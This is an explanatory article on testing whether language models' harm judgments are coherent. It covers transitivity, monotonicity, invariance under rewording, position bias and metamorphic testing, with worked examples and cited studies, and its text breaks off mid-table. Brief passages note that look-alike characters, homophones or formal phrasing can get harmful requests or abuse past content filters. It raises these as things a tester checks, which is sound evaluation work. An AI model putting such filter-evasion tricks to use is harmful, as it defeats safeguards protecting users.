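# Testing whether AI systems rank harms coherently

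## What a coherent ordering of harms is and what testing it can show

People regularly ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make harm judgments, such as which of two acts is worse, how serious an injury is, or whether a request is too dangerous to answer. A model's harm judgments are coherent when they are consistent with each other under stated rules, for instance when they all fit a single ordering from least bad to worst, with ties allowed. Researchers test for coherence by asking one model many related questions and comparing its answers with each other, so they don't need a list of correct answers.

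*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a language model has to choose among three military targets. Striking any of them would help the operation equally, so only the collateral damage differs. Striking Target A would force civilians to watch enemy soldiers die, striking Target B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking Target C would destroy an important religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and it may well offer a respectable reason each time.

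Suppose we give each target a severity score, with higher meaning worse. To match the verdicts, A's score must exceed B's, B's must exceed C's, and C's must exceed A's. A's score would then have to exceed itself, which is impossible. So the model cannot have reached these verdicts by scoring each target on one fixed scale and picking the worse. A circular set of verdicts like this is called a cycle.

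### Judging acts and judging texts

The question about the targets calls for a moral judgment, which rates how bad an act or outcome is. Models also make classifying judgments, which rate how harmful a piece of text is, such as a user's request or a chatbot's reply.

Moral judgments matter wherever an organisation takes a model's advice on a hard choice. Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as fields where models already help with decisions and where one moral value often has to give way to another. Classifying judgments determine what gets through a filter. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the guide to a filter that developers add to their own products, sets out a severity scale from 0 to 7 for text about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. By default, Microsoft filters the output of text models in its catalogue at medium severity and above.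 That cut-off only makes sense if the scale puts harms in the right order. If the filter scored a bomb threat below a crude insult, it could block the insult and let the threat through.

A model can rank events by how bad they are and texts by how harmful they are, and the two rankings can differ without contradiction. Microsoft's violence scale measures the consequences of showing someone a text, so a sentence about lions killing one another sits at level 1 even though it describes deaths. Instructions for hurting a particular person sit at level 5 even if nobody ever follows them. A model may therefore consistently hold that a massacre is worse than a burglary and that a burglar's manual is more harmful than a history of the massacre. A tester who mixes the two questions will mistake such answers for incoherence.

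The errors a test can find also depend on the form of the system's answers. A filter that gives every text one harm score cannot produce a cycle in a single pass, because numbers have a fixed order. It can still give a more harmful text a lower score, or change the score when someone rephrases the text. Pairwise verdicts can have both of these errors and can also form cycles.

### Four rules and four harms

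Take four harms:

- the short fracture: a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's arm, and it heals in six weeks
- the lasting fracture: the same accident, but the arm never regains its full use
- the theft: a thief takes a month's wages from a shop worker
- the lie: a colleague's lie costs an office worker their job

Four harms make six pairs. Suppose a model judges the lasting fracture worse than the other three, the lie worse than both the theft and the short fracture, and those last two equally bad. The notation $x \succeq y$ means that the model judges $x$ at least as bad as $y$.

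*Completeness* means that for any two harms, $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$. If both hold, the harms tie. A tie satisfies completeness, but a refusal or an answer of "I can't compare these" does not. People's preferences can have such gaps too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot choose between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend. Many tests use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options. Every pair then gets an answer by design, so completeness in such a test is not evidence that the model had a view on the pair.

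*Transitivity* means that if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$. The model judges the lasting fracture worse than the lie and the lie worse than the theft, so to be transitive it has to judge the lasting fracture worse than the theft. Transitivity also applies to ties. The short fracture ties with the theft, so the model has to judge the lie worse than the short fracture too.

When there are only a few harms, random verdicts can easily produce a coherent ordering. Four harms make six pairs. If ties are excluded, those pairs allow 64 patterns of verdicts, and 24 of them are coherent orderings, so random verdicts would pass three times in eight. Seven harms make 21 pairs, and random verdicts would then pass about once in 400 attempts.

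*Monotonicity* means that a harm made worse in one respect, all else equal, never counts as less bad. Among the four harms, it applies directly only to the two fractures, because no other pair differs in a single respect. Combined with transitivity, it also constrains how the fractures rank against the other harms. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) bases its test on this combination, using preferences over many sorts of outcome. For example, suppose a model judges the short fracture worse than the theft, but the theft worse than the lasting fracture. This reversal creates a cycle if the model also judges the lasting fracture worse than the short one, as it surely should.

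*Invariance* means that a judgment stays the same when only morally irrelevant features of the question change, such as which option comes first. People often violate it. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some saw how many patients in a hundred survived each treatment, and others saw the same statistics presented as deaths. Among those shown survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those shown mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

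Some of the rules are easier to dispute than others. Tversky and Kahneman regard invariance and dominance as essential to rational choice. Dominance, which is closely related to monotonicity, requires choosing an option that is better in one state of the world and at least as good in every other. They thought transitivity was open to question, and some philosophers reject it. A model whose choice changes when the options swap places is therefore harder to defend than one whose preferences among very different harms form a cycle.

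### From verdicts to numbers

Completeness and transitivity are together exactly the conditions for giving harms severity scores. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* include the standard theorem that a relation $\succeq$ on a finite set of items is complete and transitive if and only if each item $x$ can be given a numerical score $u(x)$ such that $x \succeq y$ exactly when $u(x) \geq u(y)$.

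One half of the theorem rules out the three targets. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so verdicts that break either rule cannot match any numbers. We can show the other half by giving each harm a score equal to the number of harms it is at least as bad as, including itself. The lasting fracture gets 4 and the lie gets 3. The short fracture and the theft get 2 each, because each counts itself and the other.

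This always works when the rules hold. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity $x$ is at least as bad as everything that $y$ is at least as bad as, so $x$'s count is at least as high as $y$'s. If $x$ is not at least as bad as $y$, then by completeness $y$ is strictly worse than $x$. Then $y$'s count includes everything in $x$'s count and also $y$ itself, so it is higher than $x$'s.

The scores give only the order of the harms. Replacing 4, 3, 2, 2 with 900, 7, 1, 1 would represent the same verdicts equally well, so the scores don't show whether the lasting fracture is twice as bad as the theft. Measuring how much worse one harm is than another takes more evidence than a ranking provides. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that large models have coherent utilities that capture these differences, but this is disputed.

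The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be hard to see what a measurement in metres could mean. It is just as hard to see what a severity rating of 6 could mean when it comes from a model that judges harm A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

There is also a practical argument against cyclic rankings, the money pump. Suppose a planner relies on the model's verdicts about the three targets and will pay a little to exchange a worse target for a less bad one. Starting from A, the planner pays to switch to B, then to C, then back to A, and ends up with the original target and less money. Philosophers have used such cases since the 1950s to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson (2022) concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that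 the simple version fails against someone who foresees the whole series of trades and turns one down, but he constructs other versions that still work.

### Verdicts as probabilities

A language model's verdict on a pair of harms can vary from run to run, which the discussion so far has ignored. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a single character. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. A setting called temperature controls how closely the pick follows the probabilities. Unless the settings always select the most probable token, the same model can rate the lie as worse on one run and the theft as worse on the next.

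Wasson and colleagues measure a model's preference before it samples an answer. They label the options 1 and 2, tell the model to reply with only a number, and read off the probabilities of those two tokens. If "1" had probability 0.63 and "2" had 0.35, dividing each by their sum would give the first option a choice probability of about 0.64. This step ignores little of the probability, since the two labels together had more than 98% of it on average in all five models they tested.

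The alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Ajayi and colleagues asked a model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Counting also works for models that reason at length before answering, but Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to get token probabilities.

Once a preference is a number between 0 and 1, each rule needs a version that allows for chance. To test invariance, a tester can compare the share of verdicts that change when the prompt changes (the flip rate) with the share that change when the identical prompt is run again (the noise floor). Only the excess over the noise floor is evidence that the model violates invariance.

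Monotonicity requires that the probability of picking a harm as the worse option never fall as the harm grows. Ajayi and colleagues give an example with seven versions of one item, each compared with the same alternative. Choice probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth value were 0.48, the series would fail, because 0.48 is lower than the 0.50 before it. This test is stricter than looking for cycles, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 fails it even though the model still picks the same side most of the time.

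Transitivity is more awkward. The obvious approach is to take the majority verdict on each pair and check whether those verdicts form an ordering. A stricter tester might require nine choices in ten to agree with the ordering. But majorities can run in a circle even when no single judgment is confused. Imagine a model that draws a fresh ranking every time, worst harm first:

| Ranking drawn | How often |
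|---|---|
| theft, lie, short fracture | 40% |
| lie, short fracture, theft | 20% |
| short fracture, theft, lie | 20% |
| short fracture, lie, theft | 20% |

Each row is a coherent ordering, but the theft ranks above the lie, the lie above the short fracture, and the short fracture above the theft, each 60% of the time. Wasson and colleagues use the same percentages to show that a mixture of orderings can fail the majority test, so they test for mixtures separately. A cycle of majorities rules out a single ranking with occasional slips, but not a mixture of several rankings.

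### Testing without an answer key

One can test a calculator by looking up the right answers. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. The problem is especially hard when judging the severity of harms. Nearly everyone will agree about the two fractures, but no authority can settle whether a lie that costs someone a job is worse than the theft of a month's wages. Comparing a model's answers with a poll would only show whether the model agrees with the people polled.

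*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way around the problem for ordinary software. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network is large, checking the answer is impractical. But when every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ has to equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. So the tester swaps $x$ and $y$ and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

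A rule of this sort, which defines how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way, is called a metamorphic relation. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends using these relations to test software built on language models, mainly because doing so saves work. The tester writes the relation once, then generates as many original inputs and altered follow-ups as needed without labelling any of them. Invariance is one such relation, since rewording the question should not change the verdict. Monotonicity is another, with a follow-up that makes one harm worse. Transitivity links three questions instead of two.

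Contradictions also let a tester work out a minimum number of errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. If a true ordering of harms exists, a cycle among three harms contains at least one wrong verdict, whatever that ordering is. Ten cycles with no pair of harms in common therefore contain at least ten wrong verdicts.

False alarms are the main weakness of metamorphic testing. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, covering general language tasks such as sentiment analysis, and found an average failure rate of 18%. When they checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. The others often came from alterations that had accidentally changed the meaning. This can easily happen in tests about harm. Replacing "killed" with "murdered" adds intent, which a careful judge ought to respond to, even though the change looks like a paraphrase.

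A collection of metamorphic relations may also miss faults that nobody thought to look for. In *Revealed Rationality*, an economist's proposal for testing AI systems, Andrews (2026) favours rules that come with an "if and only if" theorem, like the one for severity scores. If a model's pairwise verdicts are complete and transitive, some scale fits all of them, and no further analysis of those verdicts can show otherwise. That guarantee covers only the verdicts already collected, so the model's next verdict could still be inconsistent with them.

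### Coherent and terrible

The guarantee also does not make the scale a good one. Andrews writes that a model can satisfy every axiom and act on well-defined beliefs and values that "could be terrible". If the example ordering is reversed, so that the theft and the short fracture are worst and the lasting fracture is least bad, it is still complete and transitive, and it can stay the same under any amount of rewording. Only a test of monotonicity reveals the problem, because that rule depends on knowing that a permanent injury is worse than a temporary one.

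Wasson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat an ordering as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence, which they define as giving appropriate answers in response to the morally relevant considerations. A process with no moral content could also produce an ordering. For example, a model might rank harms by how angrily people write about them. Ajayi and colleagues think trust requires values that are both reasonable and coherent. If a model's values are reasonable in each case but incoherent, the answers people have checked may all be acceptable but not help predict the next one.

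The rules do have some moral content, though. Suppose a model judges any harm to a citizen worse than any harm to a foreigner, and ranks harms sensibly within each group. It passes on completeness, transitivity and monotonicity. Whether it passes on invariance depends on whether the testers list nationality as morally irrelevant. Most would, and the model would fail, but the testers have to make that moral judgment themselves.

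## Choosing the harms and putting the question

Before asking a model anything, a tester makes moral judgments in choosing the harms and deciding what would make each of them worse. Those choices and the form of the question limit which failures the test can reveal.

### Three ways to build the set

To look for cycles, a tester needs a set of harms of different kinds, with no assumed order of severity, and compares each harm with every other. A set of $n$ harms gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ groups of three, and each group of three could contain a cycle. Twenty harms give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

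The harms should be close enough in severity that the model's ranking is hard to predict. Nearly any model will rank a massacre as worse than a burglary and a burglary as worse than a rude remark. Developers' guidance can be a poor source of hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples in OpenAI's guidance for its models have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what a model should do when a case is difficult.

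To test monotonicity, the tester builds a harm ladder, a series of versions of one harm, each worse than the last in a single respect. A ladder might run from one broken arm to two, five and twenty. The direct question of whether five broken arms are worse than two is probably too easy to be informative. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios. In every pair, one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk, and all twelve models favoured it.

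Comparing each rung with the same outside harm is more demanding, as Ajayi and colleagues did with seven versions of one item. The outside harm should sit near the middle of the ladder. If it is far worse than every rung, the model will pick it almost every time, and the probabilities of picking the rungs will be too close to zero to show a reversal.

A crossed set combines each of several harms with each of several goods. For example, three side effects (a week of nausea, a year of nausea and permanent deafness) and three benefits (clearing up a rash, relieving migraines and preventing a stroke) make nine possible drugs, and the tester asks which of them the model would approve. A model that accepts deafness from a drug that prevents a stroke should also accept a week of nausea from one. The side effects should keep the same order whichever benefit comes with them, so the crossed set also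 tests invariance. This only works if the goods don't alter the harms, and deafness, for instance, matters less in a drug for people who are already deaf.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each offering two actions with several values attached. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public, with honesty, courage and compassion on one side and independence and privacy on the other. The dilemmas resemble questions people really ask, but a single choice doesn't show which of the several values decided it.

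### Six ways to make a harm worse

A tester who builds a ladder of harms claims that each rung is worse than the last. It helps if the model's developer has publicly made the same claim. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give a potential harm. The list covers five of the six respects below.

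| Respect | Less bad | Worse | In Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | a bruised arm | a broken arm | yes |
| Number of victims | one pedestrian hurt | three hurt | yes |
| Probability | a 1% risk of breaking someone's arm | a 10% risk | yes |
| Duration | six weeks in plaster | six months in plaster | no |
| Irreversibility | surgery could restore the arm | nothing could | yes, under severity |
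| Lack of consent | the victim agreed to a boxing match | the victim agreed to nothing | yes |

If Claude judged an injury to three people less bad than the same injury to one, it would depart from a standard its developer has published. Rating an injury less bad when it lasts longer would be a failure only in the tester's judgment, although few people would dispute that judgment.

Anthropic also includes the vulnerability of the people involved, whether Claude caused the harm directly or helped someone else cause it, and whether the information was freely available anyway. Some of these concern Claude's part in a harm, so they are more suitable for a test about which requests to answer than for one about which of two events is worse.

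OpenAI published the current version of its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents harm minimization as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That definition clearly covers severity, numbers and probability, but it names none of the six respects, so testers can't turn it into ladders as directly as they can Anthropic's list.

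Two of the respects, risk and consent, apply to acts rather than outcomes. A fracture is just as severe if the risk of it was only 10%, and consent changes the wrong done to the victim without changing the injury. For a ladder that varies either one, the question should therefore be how bad the act was. Duration and irreversibility are also hard to separate. The lasting fracture in the earlier example is worse than the short one in both respects. That pair still has a clear order because both differences make the lasting fracture worse, but a ladder meant to measure duration alone needs injuries that all heal.

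For requests, probability means the chance that someone will misuse the answer. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders are malicious, because those senders could do little damage. A tester could write 16 requests by combining four levels of severity with four proportions of malicious senders. If the benefits are equal and the model refuses one request, it should also refuse every request where the potential harm is at least as severe and misuse is at least as likely.

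### Five ways of asking

The costs below are for a set of 20 harms, with ten answers to each prompt wherever answers vary from run to run.

| Form of question | Calls to the model | What it hides | Which models allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 3,800 | ties | all |
| Numerical rating | 200 | cycles, and gaps finer than the scale | all |
| Ranking the whole list | 10 | cycles, and the size of the gaps | all that can handle a list of that length |
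| Free text read by a classifier | 3,800 long answers and 3,800 readings | the classifier's mistakes | all |
| First-token probabilities | 380 | the effect of reasoning | open-weight models and some commercial ones |

Forced choice requires many questions because the tester asks about 190 pairs in two orders, ten times each. But it can reveal a cycle, and a program can score the answers without interpreting them.

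Ratings take far less work to collect than choices but, like a filter's harm scores, cannot form a cycle in a single pass. They are also coarse. If a model rates 20 harms from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, at least ten of the harms must share a score with another. Ratings are most useful alongside choices. A model that rates the lie at 7 and the theft at 6, then picks the theft as worse, has contradicted itself even if its ratings and its choices are each coherent.

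A ranked list is transitive by design, so a single one is no evidence that the system's judgments are transitive. The tester has to shuffle the harms, ask again and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Free text is the closest of the five to what people get from a chatbot, and it can give different results from short answers. Nair and Wang compared the two in small open-weight models (anyone can download their internals) from five families. For the short answers, each model chose an action in every dilemma. The researchers scored 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players of team-based online games. If a model chose to have Emma disclose her status, that counted as a win for honesty and courage over privacy.

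For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher. The value preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Long answers didn't agree well with each other either, and the five-argument answers matched the longer ones less closely than the ten- and twenty-argument answers matched each other. Versions of the models with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, were somewhat more consistent.

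Part of the mismatch probably comes from the measurements. Choosing an action and putting arguments in order are different tasks, and GPT-4o's labels will contain some errors. The study also used small models and tested values in general rather than the severity of harms. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that an ordering built from one-word verdicts will reappear in a model's essays.

Reading first-token probabilities takes only one call per prompt. Anyone can read them from an open-weight model, but for commercial models, access depends on the provider. Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities directly from Google's Gemini in most of their tests but sampled Claude and GPT models repeatedly.

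"A", "a" and "A" with a space before it are separate tokens, so Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all such variants. Llama 3.1 70B still put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were neither label. Such a token may begin a refusal or may only be formatting, such as an asterisk before a bold letter.

### Refusals, ties and settings

Suppose a tester asks a model 20 times whether the theft or the lie is worse. The model refuses 12 times, picks the lie six times and picks the theft twice. If the tester drops the refusals, the model picks the lie 75% of the time, but that figure rests on only eight answers. Buchanan and Foster leave invalid replies out of the choice probability and report their share separately, which makes sense for harms too. A model may also refuse selectively. If it refuses mainly on the worst harms on a ladder, the remaining answers mostly cover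 the milder ones, and even a coherent result leaves the worst harms largely untested.

Offering "equally bad" as a third answer lets a model report a tie, but it also lets the model avoid hard comparisons and might change the odds between the other two answers. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio worse than both of the others, the odds between the original two shifted in all seven open-weight models. They scored this from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no shift, and the models ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A shift from even odds to about 15 to 1 would score 0.12. The effect of "equally bad" could be smaller, because it isn't an inferior option of that kind. A tester can check by asking about the same pairs with and without it.

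Temperature affects how strong a preference looks. In a one-token choice, halving the temperature squares the odds. If a model picks the lie 60% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 3 to 2. At temperature 0.5 they are 9 to 4, or 69%, and at 0.1 the model picks the lie 98% of the time. At temperature 0 it always picks the lie, so the tester can't tell a 51% preference from a 99% one. Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1 throughout.

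With reasoning switched on, the tester has to count finished answers, and each one takes more compute. The tester should match the setting to the system's use, turning reasoning off for a filter that must respond at once and on for an adviser that deliberates. This does not settle whether a one-token choice predicts what the model does later.

Counting answers introduces sampling error. With 20 answers, a model with no preference will produce a split of 14 to 6 or wider about 12% of the time. The margin of error near an even split is about 22 percentage points with 20 answers, 14 with 50 and 10 with 100. Buchanan and Foster used between 20 and 50 answers for the models they sampled. To estimate preferences efficiently, they recommend a broad first round followed by extra repeats on the close pairs, since more answers add little where the model nearly always picks the same option.

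### Position bias

Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. The simplest check is to offer the same option twice. If A and B both read "a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's arm", a model has no reason to call either one worse, so each label should get half the probability.

Buchanan and Foster ran this check by pairing portfolios with themselves. They called the property reflexivity and measured it as

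$$R = 1 - \frac{|P_A - P_B|}{P_A + P_B},$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities of the two labels. An even split scores 1, and a model that always picks the same label scores 0. A split of 58 to 42 scores 0.84. They also showed seven of the models pairs of different portfolios in both orders, and counted how often the model picked the same position both times. The last column gives that share for trade-offs, in which one portfolio had the higher return and the other had less risk.

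| Model | Reflexivity | Trade-offs decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 15% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 20% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | not reported |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | not reported |
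| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | not reported |

The five commercial models, which are Claude and GPT models, have the lowest scores, all close to zero. Sampling error can't explain scores this low, because a perfectly even model would average about 0.82 if the tester sampled 20 answers per pair.

A low score alone does not discredit a model, because a model that must choose between identical options has to break the tie somehow. But Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position also affected choices between different portfolios. It decided 14% of the trade-offs and 42% of the comparisons between portfolios that the model valued about equally, though none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both counts. These results contradict their main text, which says that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and so has no economic consequence.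 Tests of harm judgments are exposed to the same problem because they depend on close comparisons.

The identical-options score is also a poor predictor of how often position decides a real choice. Gemma 4 scored zero, yet position decided only 4% of its trade-offs, the lowest share of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, but position decided 14% of its trade-offs. This is probably because Gemma 4 responded much more strongly to the portfolios' merits, which usually outweighed the effect of position.

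The score also depends on wording and layout. Ministral 3 went from 0.09 to 0.72 when the same choice appeared in a more compact layout, and Gemma 2 fell from 0.80 to 0.17 when the instructions were reworded. A tester should run the check with exactly the same prompt as the main test.

When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four. With two otherwise equally attractive options, Llama 3.1 8B would have picked the first 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias switched to favoring the second option. Larger models trained to reason at length may behave differently. Training can reduce the bias, at least on the task used for training. After fine-tuning on portfolio choices, with a penalty for treating identical options unequally, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B each scored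 0.99.

The usual remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders. Suppose a model calls the lie worse than the theft 90% of the time when the lie comes first, but only 40% of the time when the theft comes first. The majority answer changes with the order, and the average of the two rates is 65% for the lie.

Buchanan and Foster average on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because a constant bonus for coming first then cancels out. Let $s$ be the preference for calling the lie worse and $b$ the bonus for the first position. The log-odds of picking the first option are

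- $s + b = \ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$ when the lie comes first
- $-s + b = \ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$ when the theft comes first

Half the difference gives $s = 0.90$, which corresponds to choosing the lie 71% of the time if there were no position bias. Half the sum gives $b = 1.30$, which would raise the chance of choosing the first harm from 50% to 79% in an otherwise even choice.

To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its label, the tester can print option B above option A in half of the prompts. Swapping the harms while leaving A on top doesn't separate the two. Buchanan and Foster tried replacing A and B with randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference.

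Averaging also has a serious drawback:

| Model's behaviour | Calls the lie worse when it comes first | Calls the lie worse when it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the lie, with some position bias | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Has no preference and no position bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

When results are averaged over both orders, a model that always picks the first option gets the same 50% score as one that finds the two harms equally bad. The difference between the results in each order distinguishes the two cases, so a tester should report it with the average. First-token probabilities may reveal more. If a model picks the first option with probability 0.999 when the lie comes first and 0.990 when the theft does, 20 samples in each order will usually look like pure position bias. The log-odds still show a preference for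 calling the lie worse, equivalent to choosing it 76% of the time without the bias.

A tester who looks only at averages across both orders of presentation could pass a model that ignores the harms. If the model always picks the first option, every pair averages 50:50, so all the harms tie. That ranking is complete and transitive, rewording the options doesn't change it, and making a harm worse never makes it rank as less bad.

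## Testing whether rewording changes the verdict

To test whether rewording changes the verdict, the tester chooses what to change in a question, writes the variants and has people check that the moral facts are still the same. The tester then reruns identical prompts to measure how often the verdict changes without any rewording, and compares that rate with how often it changes between variants.

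### Choosing what to change

| Change | Example | What the verdict should do | How the change can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "takes a month's wages" becomes "steals a month's pay" | stay the same | a new word adds intent or severity |
| Option order | the theft comes before the lie instead of after it | stay the same | "the former" now points to the wrong harm |
| Irrelevant detail | the accident happens on a Tuesday | stay the same | the detail affects blame |
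| Narrator | a witness tells the story instead of the driver | stay the same | the new narrator seems more reliable |
| Language | the question is in Spanish | stay the same | the nearest word has a different moral or legal sense |
| Negated question | "which is worse?" becomes "which is less bad?" | switch to the other option | the model treats the harms as tied |

Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) count the weather as trivial, which is reasonable for a quarrel about an inheritance. But heavy rain might partly excuse a careless driver who breaks someone's arm.

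Whether a rewording should change the answer also depends on the form of the answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of a system that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "good" to "excellent" shouldn't change the label, but it could reasonably raise a score out of ten. Likewise, changing "hurt" to "badly hurt" may justify a higher severity rating without changing a pairwise verdict.

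Testers can take some relations from existing work. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 relations for language tasks. Eleven are for content moderation, such as replacing letters with similar-looking characters or words with others that sound the same. People use these tricks to get abuse past filters, so a filter's verdict should stay the same when they are used.

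### Writing the variants and checking them

A language model can write thousands of variants cheaply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for this and left it out of the models they tested, in case it favoured its own prose. They also limited the size of the edits. For example, an added irrelevant sentence could be at most 20 tokens long.

People still need to check the variants. Cho and colleagues used 36 of the 191 relations to run the roughly 560,000 tests mentioned earlier. Failure rates ranged from almost zero for some relations to 80% for one. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the group's testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

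The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation. For example, a tool meant to add a spelling mistake to a question about the capital of Chile turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers, because the software sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers. Tests of harm judgments can avoid this comparison problem by using fixed labels, but bad transformations can still cause false alarms.

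Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem either. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed on all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation. This makes sense because a model will respond consistently to a question whose meaning has changed. Reruns can expose random flips, but detecting a bad variant requires a person or another reliable check.

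Such checks are harder than they look. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 altered dilemmas, and both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in eight. Their rate of agreement implies that only one text was on both lists, so together they flagged 26. Most of the changes were minor, such as a shift in tone. Still, if a quarter of the variants contain an unintended change, those changes could account for a few percentage points of the flip rate.

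Reviewers should check the variants before anyone looks at the verdicts. If they inspect only the pairs whose verdicts flipped, they will remove bad variants from the failures and leave equally bad ones among the passes, which makes the model look more stable than it is.

### Telling flips from noise

If a model ranks the lie as worse than the theft 90% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. The disagreement rate is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model ranks the lie as worse. This noise floor is highest for close comparisons, so the tester should measure it on the same questions as the flip rate.

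Suppose a filter labels 1,000 requests "harmful" or "acceptable". The tester runs the original requests once as a reference, runs them again unchanged, and runs two reworded versions, one with spelling mistakes and one in formal language.

| Second run | Changed to "acceptable" | Changed to "harmful" | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical requests | 30 | 30 | 6% | none |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 50 | 10% | none |
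| Formal language | 80 | 20 | 10% | 6 points towards "acceptable" |

Both reworded versions exceed the noise floor by four percentage points, more than chance would usually produce with 1,000 requests. Spelling mistakes make the filter more erratic, while formal language makes it more lenient. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split of 80 to 20 or wider would happen about once in a billion tries. Leniency is probably the more serious fault, because anyone who discovers it can get harmful requests past the filter by writing formally.

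The flip rate misses any shift that leaves the majority verdict unchanged. If rewording lowers the probability of a choice from 95% to 60%, the verdict stays the same even though the model's preference is much weaker. A tester with access to choice probabilities should compare those as well. At temperature 0, the noise floor may fall almost to zero even for a model that is almost evenly split between two verdicts, so a flip can reflect a very small change in preference.

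### How four models judged 2,939 dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say they needed more information. The researchers ran each original post three times and took the most common verdict as the reference.

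The researchers then made 11 altered versions of each post. Three had surface edits, such as a missing sentence or an irrelevant extra one. Two changed what they call the point of view. Six added a persuasive line, such as a claim that the narrator's friends agreed with them. In all, the models gave 129,156 verdicts on altered posts.

The researchers also varied the prompt format. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate field for developers' standing instructions. The last two columns of the table come from a smaller test on 100 unaltered posts.

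| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion | Point of view | Explanation first | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
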